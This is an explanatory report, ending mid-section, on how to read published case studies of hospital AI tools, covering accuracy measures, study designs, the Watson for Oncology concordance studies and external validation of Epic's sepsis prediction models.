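# Healthcare AI Case Studies: How to Judge What They Show About Accuracy, Clinical Decisions and Patient Outcomes

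## Terms, kinds of study and the steps from a model's output to a patient's outcome

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to warn staff that a patient is getting worse, mark suspicious areas on scans, check treatment plans and draft consultation notes. Most of these tools use machine learning, in which a developer fits a model to many past cases and the model then produces a score, a label or a text for a new patient. After a hospital installs such a tool, its own staff, the vendor or a research group often publishes an account of how it went. In this report, a case study is any published account of one tool in use at one or a few sites, whatever its design, from a vendor's web page with two percentages on it to a controlled comparison of thousands of patients.

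Deployment means using a tool in live care, where its output can reach staff. A sepsis model that a hospital has bought but is still testing in the background is not deployed until its warnings appear on a ward nurse's screen. Deployed tools differ in how much a person checks. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tools whose output a staff member reviews before anything happens, tools that start an action which staff check afterwards, and tools that do a task alone and hand over only the cases that meet preset criteria. Most case studies concern the first kind.

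### The tools

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice while the clinician is deciding on care. *Clinical Decision Support*, from the US government's health IT office (ONC), uses the term broadly, to include alerts and reminders, order sets for particular conditions, documentation templates and diagnostic support. A common example is a warning, triggered by a rule someone wrote, that appears when a doctor orders penicillin for a patient whose record lists an allergy to it. *Bridging the Gap* (Peek, Capurro and colleagues, 2024) calls support rule-based when experts write its logic, as in this example, and AI-based when an algorithm derives the logic from data. A deterioration score that combines dozens of vital signs and blood results is AI-based.

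Diagnostic AI detects or classifies disease from images, signals or records. A familiar example is a program that outlines a possible tumour on a chest X-ray. Diagnostic AI overlaps with decision support, since an outline that the radiologist sees before writing the report also supports a decision. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, sorted 275 publications and counted 142 as diagnostic AI and 233 as decision support or its implementation, with many counted as both. Tools that draft notes fit neither category well, because they produce text that a clinician edits.

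In the United States, some decision support software is not legally a medical device. Congress excluded certain functions in 2016, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains which ones the agency considers excluded. A hospital can therefore use a tool that the FDA has never reviewed, and case studies do not always mention the lack of review.

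### From output to outcome

A patient can benefit from a model's warning or finding only if five conditions are met in order. The data fed to the model must be usable, the output must be correct, someone able to respond must see it in time, that person must act, and the action must help. The table shows these steps for a deterioration alert.

| Step | How it can fail | What a study could measure |
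|---|---|---|
| Usable data | The nurse enters the blood pressure two hours late | Share of values missing or late |
| Correct output | The model gives a sick patient a low score | Accuracy against what later happened |
| Output seen in time | The alert goes to a doctor who has left for the day | Minutes from alert to first opening |
| Clinician acts | The nurse reads it, looks at the patient and disagrees | Share of alerts followed by a visit or an order |
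| Action helps | The patient was already on the right antibiotic | Deaths, complications, recovery |

Health informatics had this idea before the current tools existed and calls it the "information value chain". *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records* applies the chain to shared records: a clinician uses the system, retrieves information, makes a decision and starts a process such as ordering a test, and only then can an outcome change. Each step depends on the one before, and none is guaranteed. *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support* uses the same chain for intensive care to explain where tools can fail. When the clinical problem is too complex, the model can't turn the data into good information, and when it is too simple, clinicians already know what the model predicts. Even a correct, surprising prediction achieves nothing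 if staff have no treatment to offer. This fits the finding in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a review of tools in general practice, that benefits appeared more consistently where a protocol already set out what to do next, as in screening and referral.

Studies rarely follow a tool through every step from its output to patients' outcomes. Waldock, Guni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* and found that 64% reported only technical measures, with no data on clinical workflow. Xu and colleagues found workflow or process measures in 13 of their 275 publications. The true number is probably higher, because they extracted data largely from titles and abstracts. However, their selection rules favoured publications that mentioned deployment or prospective testing,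 which should have raised the count.

Trials that measure patient outcomes are even rarer among AI products that regulators have authorised. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 and could link 34 devices to one. The main endpoint was accuracy or another indirect measure of health in 28 of the 34 trials, a process measure such as workflow efficiency in three, and a patient outcome such as death or serious illness in three. The method does not fully support the title, because the team found trials through links in FDA summary documents and could easily have missed one that a university started after clearance. The breakdown of endpoints among the 34 trials is more reliable.

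Gaps in the evidence for one tool cannot be filled with accuracy, staff response or survival results from studies of other tools. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* covers ten studies of different tools and populations, which examined different steps between a model's output and a patient's outcome. An electrocardiogram tool found more cases in a trial, a dementia algorithm on its own did not, and neither of the two trials that measured outcomes important to patients showed a benefit. These results cannot be combined into one path from output to outcome because no single tool was followed through every step.

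### What the accuracy figures mean

Most prediction models give each patient a score. The most common summary of how good the scores are is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The AUROC measures only how well the scores rank patients, and nurses don't see that ranking. To produce alerts, the hospital has to choose an alert threshold, the score above which the tool notifies someone.

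Setting a threshold makes it possible to calculate three more figures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and it is the closest of the three to what staff experience.

A model with high sensitivity and specificity can still produce mostly false alerts when few patients have the condition. Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% is used on 1,000 ward patients, 30 of whom have the condition. It flags 24 of those 30 patients and 97 of the other 970. Only 24 of the 121 alerts are correct, so the positive predictive value is just under 20%, and the ward gets about four false alerts for every true one. In a unit where 150 of 1,000 patients have the condition,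 the same sensitivity and specificity would give 120 true alerts and 85 false ones. Raising the alert threshold on the ordinary ward would reduce the number of false alerts, but the model would also miss more patients who have the condition.

Suppose staff see 16 of the 24 true alerts in time. Eight of those 16 patients are already on the right treatment, so doctors change treatment only for the other eight, and the change improves the outcome for two of them. The hospital could truthfully publish "detects 80% of cases" or "staff saw two thirds of true alerts in time", although the tool helped only two of the 30 patients who had the condition. A difference of two patients in 1,000 is also small enough to be hidden by ordinary variation from month to month.

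Many papers write "AUC" for AUROC, but "AUC" just means "area under the curve" and can refer to other curves. The review by Waldock and colleagues lists a bleeding-risk model with an AUROC of 0.771 and, in a separate column, an AUC of 0.113. An AUROC of 0.113 would be far worse than guessing, so the second number must be a different measure, probably the area under a curve that plots positive predictive value against sensitivity. The review's pooled AUC of 0.652 seems to mix the two measures, so it deserves little weight.

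### Kinds of study under one label

In retrospective validation, the simplest design, researchers run the model on old records and compare its output with what happened. This tests whether the output is correct, usually on data that they have had time to clean. The test is stronger when it is an external validation, where the patients come from places or periods that the developers did not use to build the model. Most published studies are retrospective; only 24% of the studies Waldock and colleagues reviewed involved prospective deployment.

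In silent mode, also known as shadow mode or a silent trial, a hospital runs the model on live data without showing its output to staff. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London. A model predicted length of stay at each of 1,052 admissions to the hospital's heart services between January and June 2024, and the team hid the predictions from clinicians until it could compare them with the actual stays. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an English hospital service that ran a chest X-ray tool in silent mode and reviewed the outputs afterwards.

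Silent mode tests the data and the correctness of the output under local conditions, and it gives a forecast of how many alerts staff would face. Once staff act on alerts, a prevented emergency looks like a false alarm in the records, so a model can appear to get worse because the response to it works, as Poursoltan and colleagues point out. Silent mode avoids this problem because staff do not see the output, but for the same reason it cannot show whether they would act on it or whether patients would benefit. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* included 75 articles, nearly all of which reported measures such as AUC and predictive values, while far fewer checked the outputs against the clinical truth at the site. No formal guidelines for such trials exist yet, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*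 (2026).

In a quality-improvement report, the people running a service describe a local problem, the change they made and a few figures they tracked while adjusting it. The change usually combines the tool with training and a new response protocol. Most of the figures are process measures, which record what staff did, such as time to antibiotics, so the report gives evidence about whether staff see the tool's output and act on it. A patient outcome is what happened to the patient, such as death, complication or recovery.

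A before-and-after study compares patient outcomes before and after a tool is introduced. The difference also includes the effects of anything else that changed in the hospital over that period.

Interview studies cover the middle steps, where a clinician sees a model's advice and either follows it or doesn't. They can explain a pattern but can't measure its size. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, some participants saw little value in a system that repeats their own reasoning from the same variables, which would explain many ignored alerts. Opinions are also the most common kind of evidence on implementation. Of 31 recent papers that Peek and colleagues reviewed, 22 gathered the views of clinicians and other stakeholders, while three tested whether an implementation was feasible. Studies of opinion don't always involve a working tool, so readers should check whether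 the people quoted had used one.

A randomised trial uses chance to decide who gets the tool. When randomising individual patients isn't sensible, because the same nurse would see alerts for some and not for others, a cluster-randomised trial assigns whole wards or clinicians instead. The usual intention-to-treat analysis compares the groups as assigned, whether or not staff used the tool. This keeps the comparison fair and counts any failure to use the tool as part of the result. Only a randomised trial tests all five steps together with a like-for-like comparison, but it gives less information about which step failed unless the researchers also recorded what staff did.

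In one trial from *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of 54 randomised trials, the AI found substantially more potentially missing diagnoses than standard practice, but clinicians accepted few of the alerts and later quality measures did not significantly improve. Across the review, 74.1% of trials reported effects in a positive direction. This is somewhat encouraging, but the figure doesn't measure how large the effects were, and some of the outcomes were organisational.

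### How seldom the middle of the chain gets written up

A hospital considering an AI tool needs to know why it succeeded or failed elsewhere, but published accounts give little information about this. *Real-World Barriers to and Facilitators of Implementing AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) looked for primary research on tools in real clinical use. Of the 494 articles its reviewers read in full, 13 qualified, and nine of those named specific factors that had helped or hindered the implementation. Most of the rejected articles either did not report an implementation or described it in too little detail.

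The figure of 13 out of 494 doesn't measure how many hospitals leave their AI implementations unreported. The review's search ended in May 2022, before the current wave of language-model tools, and its strict definition left out much image analysis. Five of the thirteen systems did not use machine learning, and one of those accounts dates from 2002. The reviewers also suspect that failed and abandoned projects are missing. Thirteen accounts is a small sample, but all of them had already passed a test for describing implementation, and four still included no explicit barrier or aid. None of the other nine mentioned cost.

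## What was installed, who wrote the account and what a single case can prove

A hospital that buys an AI tool installs one version of it, with settings chosen by the vendor or local staff. Both the version and the settings can change within months, so the product's name alone doesn't identify exactly what was installed. Watson for Oncology, a program that IBM sold from the mid-2010s to suggest cancer treatments, is a good example for practising the first checks because many hospitals tested it and published their results.

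### The first checks

A reader needs to know the exact software version to tell whether the vendor still sells what the hospital tested. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested Watson version 18.3 on patients with stomach cancer at a hospital in Qingdao, China. IBM reported 11 software releases in a single year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds*.

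Local tuning matters as much. Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand adapted Watson to the Japanese guidelines that its oncologists follow for stomach cancer, so its experience with that cancer may not apply to a hospital that uses Watson unmodified. Readers should also check whether a hospital that tuned a tool then tested it on patients other than those used for the tuning.

The account should also give the alert threshold or its equivalent. Watson had no numerical threshold, but it sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", and researchers had to decide whether the middle group counted as a match. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled seven studies that gave the full breakdown for 1,738 patients. The doctors' choice was a "recommended" treatment in 55% of cases, and the figure rose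 to 84% when "for consideration" treatments were included.

Exclusions can make a tool look better in the same way, because doctors in the clinic also see the patients a study leaves out. Tian and colleagues began with 373 patients, dropped 63 whose cases lay outside Watson's scope and 75 with incomplete records, and reported agreement in 128 of the remaining 235, or 54.5%. Counting the 63 out-of-scope patients as cases where Watson had nothing to offer lowers the rate to 43%.

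The last two checks are who receives the output and what the tool replaced. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, oncologists discussed Watson's output, but the tool replaced nothing and a nurse had to spend about 90 minutes a week typing in patient data. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the health news site STAT published in Scientific American, describes a discussion in which the program suggested a chemotherapy regimen the doctors had already picked.

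Accounts often leave some of these details out. In *Artificial intelligence-enabled clinical decision support systems in preadmission testing*, a review of AI tools used before surgery, Chinn, Nemeh and Chinn (2026) recorded a missing threshold as "not reported" and counted external validation as absent if they could not confirm it. Readers can likewise avoid assuming the favourable answer when a detail is missing.

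### What one case can prove

A single case can refute a general claim. If a vendor claims its tool works in any hospital, one competent installation where it fails disproves the claim. Vendors seldom make such broad claims, though, and they can blame a failure on an old version, poor training or unusual patients. If a vendor claims only that the tool works when installed properly, no failure can refute the claim unless someone has defined proper installation in advance.

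A success establishes less. It shows that the tool can work in that hospital, with those staff and in that period, but only if nothing else explains the result. It doesn't show how often the tool would work in other hospitals.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a scholar of planning, argued in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006) that how far a case generalises depends on how the researcher chose it. A tool that fails where everything favours it will probably fail in harder places too. Success in a small hospital with no data team is better evidence that a tool will work elsewhere than success at the developer's partner hospital with engineers on site. Few hospital accounts come from sites selected for such reasons. Usually the hospital had bought the tool and had someone willing to write about it.

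Robert Yin's textbook *Case Study Research*, first published in 1984, distinguishes generalising to a population from generalising to an explanation. One hospital can't represent all hospitals, but it can test an idea such as "alerts help only where a particular nurse has the job of answering them". A hospital that benefits from alerts without such a nurse counts against the idea. Several cases test it better than one if they are chosen because the idea predicts different results in each.

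In 1963, Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley wrote that observing a single group once, after a change, has "almost no scientific value" because nothing shows what would have happened without the change. Campbell later softened this view because a detailed case yields many observations, any of which can contradict the researcher's explanation. The political scientist John Gerring (2004) argued that case studies are better at showing how a cause works than at measuring how large its effect is. For example, an observer in a hospital can see that nurses aren't opening the alerts on a screen, but can't see whether the software caused a fall in mortality.

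For *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, Khumalo and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 19 people, nearly all of them health professionals in cancer care. Other research often identifies unclear accountability and unexplained output as barriers to using AI, but these interviewees did not see them as significant obstacles when a tool reads images. They did describe colleagues relying on AI too much, a kind of detail that the averages reported in trials can hide. The researchers recruited partly through professional networks and referrals, and mostly among people already using or evaluating AI, so the interviews can't show how common these views are.

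Flyvbjerg also argues that case studies don't tend to confirm what their writers already believe, because fieldwork often contradicts what researchers expected. That argument is weaker for hospital AI, where the writers have often bought, built or championed the tool.

### Watson for Oncology and agreement with experts

IBM developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Doctors there decided which treatment the program should suggest for each kind of patient. According to the STAT investigation, the suggestions followed those doctors' preferences, and the program was not trained on past patients' outcomes. It searched the medical literature only to attach supporting articles. When another hospital compared Watson's suggestions with its own decisions, it was therefore mostly measuring how closely its doctors' practice resembled Memorial Sloan Kettering's.

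The best-known comparison comes from Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru, India. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared Watson's output with the decisions of the hospital's tumour board, a group of specialists who agree on treatment for each patient, and reported agreement in 93% of 638 breast cancers. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, broke that figure down. The board had originally chosen Watson's recommended treatment in 46% of cases. Counting treatments Watson listed "for consideration" raised the rate to 73%. Because treatments had changed since 2014, Somashekhar's team then asked the board to review the cases that did not match, without telling it where each option came from, and the rate rose to 93%.

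The board's second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it covered only the 172 or so cases that had not matched Watson's options at first. Roughly 128 of those became matches. If the board had also reviewed the 466 or so original matches and moved away from Watson's options in one in ten, the final rate would have been about 86%. The team also left out some rarer tumour types that Watson did not cover, and two trained doctors selected and entered the data, so part of the program's performance may have been due to their work.

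An earlier conference version gave 90% agreement overall, but The ASCO Post's *IBM Watson for Oncology Platform Shows High Degree of Concordance* lists its agreement as nearly 80% in cancers that had not spread and 45% in those that had. An overall rate must lie between the rates of its two parts, so these figures cannot come from the same comparison as the 90%. They fit the 73% measured before the board's second review.

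In IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, a company doctor presented the rise from 73% to 90% as a sign that Watson had kept up with the science. The same post explains the 45% by saying that Watson "wasn't wrong", because doctors had overridden sound suggestions to suit individual patients. On this reading, even low agreement would not count against Watson. Andrew Norden, then IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, told Fierce Biotech that the study was not designed to show whether Watson or the doctors were right, though he also thought the 90% validated the system as useful.

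Agreement with experts is weak evidence that a program benefits patients. When the program suggests what the doctors have already chosen, the patient gets the same treatment as before. A patient can benefit only when the program suggests a different, better option and the doctor switches to it. The higher the agreement, the fewer such patients there can be. The program and the experts can also agree because they make the same mistake.

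The best argument for measuring how often an AI agrees with specialists is that matching their advice could improve care in hospitals that have none. STAT found a hospital in Mongolia's capital that had no cancer specialists, where doctors followed Watson's advice nearly 100% of the time. The manager who described the benefit worked for the company that owned most of the hospital, and he reported no patient outcomes. Doctors without cancer training would also be the least likely to notice a bad suggestion.

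Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) used a fairer design in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, which IBM funded. They paired Watson's suggestion with the treatment that doctors at Bumrungrad had actually given, hid the source of each and asked a panel of the hospital's oncologists to judge every pair that differed. Of 313 pairs, the panel found Watson's option unacceptable in 75 and the hospital's own in 47. "Acceptable" meant in line with the hospital's practice, which favours the hospital's own treatments. Even so, the panel rejected some of them, which undermines studies that scored Watson by its agreement with ordinary care.

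In Qingdao, doctors chose the treatments without Watson, and the team entered the cases afterwards, so the program cannot have helped these patients live longer. Those whose treatment matched Watson's suggestions survived for 30.0 months on average, against 16.4 months for the others. They more often had early disease (21% were in stage I or II, against 8% of the others). The gap in survival persisted after statistical adjustment for stage, but patients who need unusual treatment are often sicker in ways that stage does not capture, and six of the others received a drug known mainly as a third-line treatment for cancer that has spread.

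Agreement also varied by location for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* lists rates for breast cancer of 93% in India, 79% in China and 70 to 76% in Thailand. Cost was the main reason for disagreement in China, and regional guidelines were often the reason in Thailand. In Qingdao, 55 patients received a drug combination common in East Asia that Watson did not offer. Counting it as a match would have raised agreement from 54.5% to 77.9%. A Danish hospital found agreement in about a third of cases, thought Watson gave too much weight to American studies and decided not to buy it. The hospital had tested Watson on only 31 cases, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about a fifth to a half.

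In 2018 STAT obtained slides that Norden had presented inside IBM in June and July 2017, after the Manipal conference result and before the journal paper he co-authored. The slides reported "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" and attributed these to training on a small number of invented cases. Becker's Hospital Review quotes a doctor at Jupiter who told IBM that the hospital had bought the product for marketing and couldn't use it for most cases. Jupiter is an American hospital, so foreign guidelines can't explain its trouble. A failure there carries more weight than the Danish one, by Flyvbjerg's reasoning.

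IBM told Fortune (2018) that the report was not "an accurate or timely representation", and neither the slides nor the coverage reported harm to a patient. The leaked slides cannot show how often the advice was unsafe. They do not contradict the Manipal paper, since a program can match doctors on breast cancer in one hospital and give bad advice elsewhere. But hospitals that relied on the published studies had no way to learn what IBM's own specialists had found. Ridley (2022) reported in *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm* that IBM agreed in January 2022 to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business.

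### Selective publication and developer authorship

The Danish hospital did not publish its result, which became widely known because reporters asked. When STAT looked in 2017, every Watson study but one had been run by a paying customer, had IBM staff among its authors, or both. The Manipal journal paper had eleven authors, four of whom were current or retired IBM employees.

Selective publication can make an ineffective tool look successful. Suppose forty hospitals install a warning system that has no effect on deaths. Death rates vary from year to year, so about twenty hospitals will see a fall by chance. If ten of those publish their results and the other thirty hospitals don't, a buyer will find ten successes and no failures, even though all ten reports may be honest.

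Nobody knows how often this happens with hospital AI, because hospitals generally have no duty to announce that they have switched a tool off. Researchers have, however, counted how many products on sale lack published evidence. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Kicky van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021) examined 100 AI products approved for sale in Europe and found no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for 64 of them. Of the 237 papers on the other 36 products, 116 (49%) were independent, meaning that vendors had neither funded nor co-written them. When the group repeated the study in 2025, 66% of 173 products had published evidence, up from 36%, but the share of independent papers had fallen to 45%.

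A Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. Vendor involvement does not make a finding false, though. Developers know their product best, and studies often would not happen without company funding. The IBM-funded Bumrungrad paper includes figures unfavourable to Watson, although its abstract omits that the panel rejected Watson's options more often than the hospital's own. Readers should still look for a second study by people with no financial interest in the product. Outsiders later did one for the Epic sepsis model and found much lower accuracy than the vendor had reported. The same caution applies to the developer-authored study of the language-model tool AI Consult.

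### What reporting guidelines ask for

Groups of researchers and journal editors have published checklists of what a study report should contain, and three of these checklists cover most serious studies of clinical AI. Because they concern what researchers report, a badly designed study can satisfy every item.

| Guideline | Kind of study | Examples of what it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Building or testing a prediction model | Source of the patients, missing data, accuracy, how the team chose any threshold |
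| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early, small-scale use in live care | Who the users were and how they trained, how often they followed the advice, changes to the tool during the study, errors |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials | Version, handling of poor-quality input, how the output fed into decisions, analysis of the tool's errors |

DECIDE-AI is the closest fit for the typical hospital case study. Its questions about users and changes made during the study are the ones vendor accounts most often leave unanswered.

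Researchers follow these checklists unevenly. Alexander Martindale and colleagues (2024) checked 65 randomised trials of AI against CONSORT-AI and found that the median trial reported 90% of the items, although only ten trials mentioned using the guideline. The items that trials often left out included the version of the algorithm, which a hospital needs in order to know whether it is buying the software that was tested. Studies of prediction models reported much less. Constanza Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2022) scored 152 machine-learning papers against the predecessor of TRIPOD+AI and found a median of 39%.

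## Does the model stay accurate at the hospital that uses it?

A model can do well in its developer's tests but worse at a hospital that buys it. The new hospital has different patients, its staff record data differently, and its doctors order tests at different points in a stay. Researchers have examined this problem most closely for a sepsis model made by Epic Systems, whose software holds the electronic health records of more than half of US patients.

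Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early antibiotics improve survival, but the first signs are vague, so doctors often can't tell early on which patients have it. Epic's model uses each patient's electronic record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes.

### Version 1

Epic built the first version of its sepsis prediction model from more than 400,000 patient encounters (hospital stays or emergency visits) at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals installed the model.

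In 2021 a team at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. With a threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Most of the 843 patients with sepsis it did flag had received antibiotics in time anyway. The remaining 183 were the patients an alert was most likely to help. Staff would have had to check 6,971 flagged patients to find them, or about 38 for each one.

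Epic disputed the study, arguing that a higher threshold would suit physicians and nurses, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. With a higher threshold, the model would have raised fewer false alerts but missed more cases than the 67% it had already missed, and its AUROC would have been the same. Michigan's threshold of 6 was also within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested.

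*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 studies that tested Epic's prediction models on hospitals' own patients. The three studies of the sepsis model gave a pooled AUROC of 0.65. Epic's model for planning end-of-life care also fell short, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with the 0.89 the company reported. However, the Epic Deterioration Index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death, had an AUROC of 0.79, almost the same as the company's figure.

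The pooled AUROC of 0.65 comes from 922,754 patients, but nine of the eleven sites belonged to one hospital network, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The other two results both came from Michigan and covered overlapping periods, so the average probably counts many stays twice. A hospital outside these two systems can't assume it will get 0.65, because the result depends heavily on its own patients.

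An Epic spokesperson replied that the review mostly covered first-generation models and that hospitals can tune the current sepsis model to their own data, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The first point is correct for sepsis, since all three studies tested version 1. But in August 2025 more than 100 organisations still used version 1, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, by Epic's count, reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

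### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It replaced the original formula with a large set of decision trees and lets each hospital refit the model to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland, all of which had tuned the model beforehand. To make the comparison fair, the team found the score at each site that would catch 60% of sepsis cases and calculated the other figures at that score.

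| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The team also ran version 1 in the background on the same patients. Its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and version 2's was higher at every site. This is better evidence of improvement than comparing Michigan's new AUROC of 0.82 with its old 0.63, because the 2021 study covered hospital stays and the new one also includes emergency visits.

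Of every 10,000 encounters at Michigan, 410 involve sepsis. The model flags 246 of them, along with 17% of the 9,590 encounters without sepsis, which is about 1,630 false alerts. At Oregon, 640 of every 10,000 encounters involve sepsis, and the model flags 384 of them and about 1,120 others. Michigan's staff get between six and seven false alerts for each true one, and Oregon's get about three. Oregon does better partly because sepsis is more common there. Even with Michigan's specificity, Oregon's positive predictive value would have been about 19%, compared with 13% at Michigan.

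MetroHealth has the highest AUROC of the four sites, but its alerts are correct less often than Oregon's because so few of its patients have sepsis. A buyer therefore can't use AUROC alone to judge how often a site's alerts will be correct.

The same score also means different things at different hospitals. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Emory's nurses would have received many more alerts if the hospital had used Michigan's threshold of 14. A hospital therefore can't choose its own threshold from a case study that reports good results elsewhere.

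The 60% sensitivity leaves out some patients with sepsis. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count yet, because those scores are erratic. Wong's team therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. They made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Counting them as cases the model could not flag lowers Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%. The harm to patients is probably smaller than that drop suggests, because the study's definition of sepsis requires doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, and doctors presumably suspected sepsis in many of these patients as soon as they arrived.

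### How researchers define sepsis

No single test establishes who had sepsis, so researchers have to determine this from records, and their methods differ. Karandeep Singh, a researcher on the 2021 study, attributed its disagreement with Epic to this difference in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of US government agencies. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but answered a less useful question.

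In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the sepsis definition by scoring version 2 on the same 198,494 encounters against three definitions. They ran the model in silent mode at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
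|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Federal measure of hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research, and training this model | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The model and the patients are the same in every row. The definition of sepsis with the highest AUROC did not give the highest share of correct alerts. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, 11% of flagged patients had sepsis under Sepsis-3, against about 7% under SEP-1 and 6% under Adult Sepsis Event. The Sepsis-3 share is higher because that definition counts more patients as having sepsis. An AUROC of 0.94 and a 6% share of correct alerts are both true of this model, so a seller and a critic could each quote an accurate figure.

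Dutta and colleagues also mention a study by Cull and colleagues (2023), which found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1 using diagnosis codes. This is the top of Epic's original range and fits Singh's explanation, although Cull's hospital may have differed from Michigan in other ways. The meta-analysis by Patel and colleagues did not include this result, so its pooled figure may be a little too low.

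Sepsis-3 and Adult Sepsis Event both count a patient as septic only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. If the model flags a patient whose sepsis everyone overlooked, the records contain no antibiotics, so the study counts the alert as false. Yet alerts like this are the most valuable ones the model can give.

Live alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. A doctor who sees a warning may order cultures and antibiotics to be safe, and those orders count toward the definition of sepsis, so the alert may be counted as correct. Wong's team collected its data after version 2 had gone live and acknowledged this risk. It found no significant change in the share of patients labelled septic, which is some evidence that the effect is small. The AUROC of 0.89 at Mass General Brigham is better evidence, because no clinician there saw the scores.

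The recorded time of onset also matters because it determines whether an alert counts as early. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. At Emory, the model's correct alerts came a median of 1.9 hours before onset. If Emory's doctors resembled those in the survey, many of these "early" alerts would have come after they had decided to treat. Sepsis is probably easier to recognise in a written case than on a busy ward, so the true gap may be shorter than seven hours.

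### Scores recorded after clinicians acted

When a doctor suspects sepsis, the hospital record soon shows orders for a blood culture, a lactate test (which helps show whether organs are getting enough oxygen) and antibiotics. Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input. A model with such inputs can give a high score because a doctor has already diagnosed sepsis.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this inflated version 1's accuracy. They calculated its accuracy three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, using an earlier cutoff each time.

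| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
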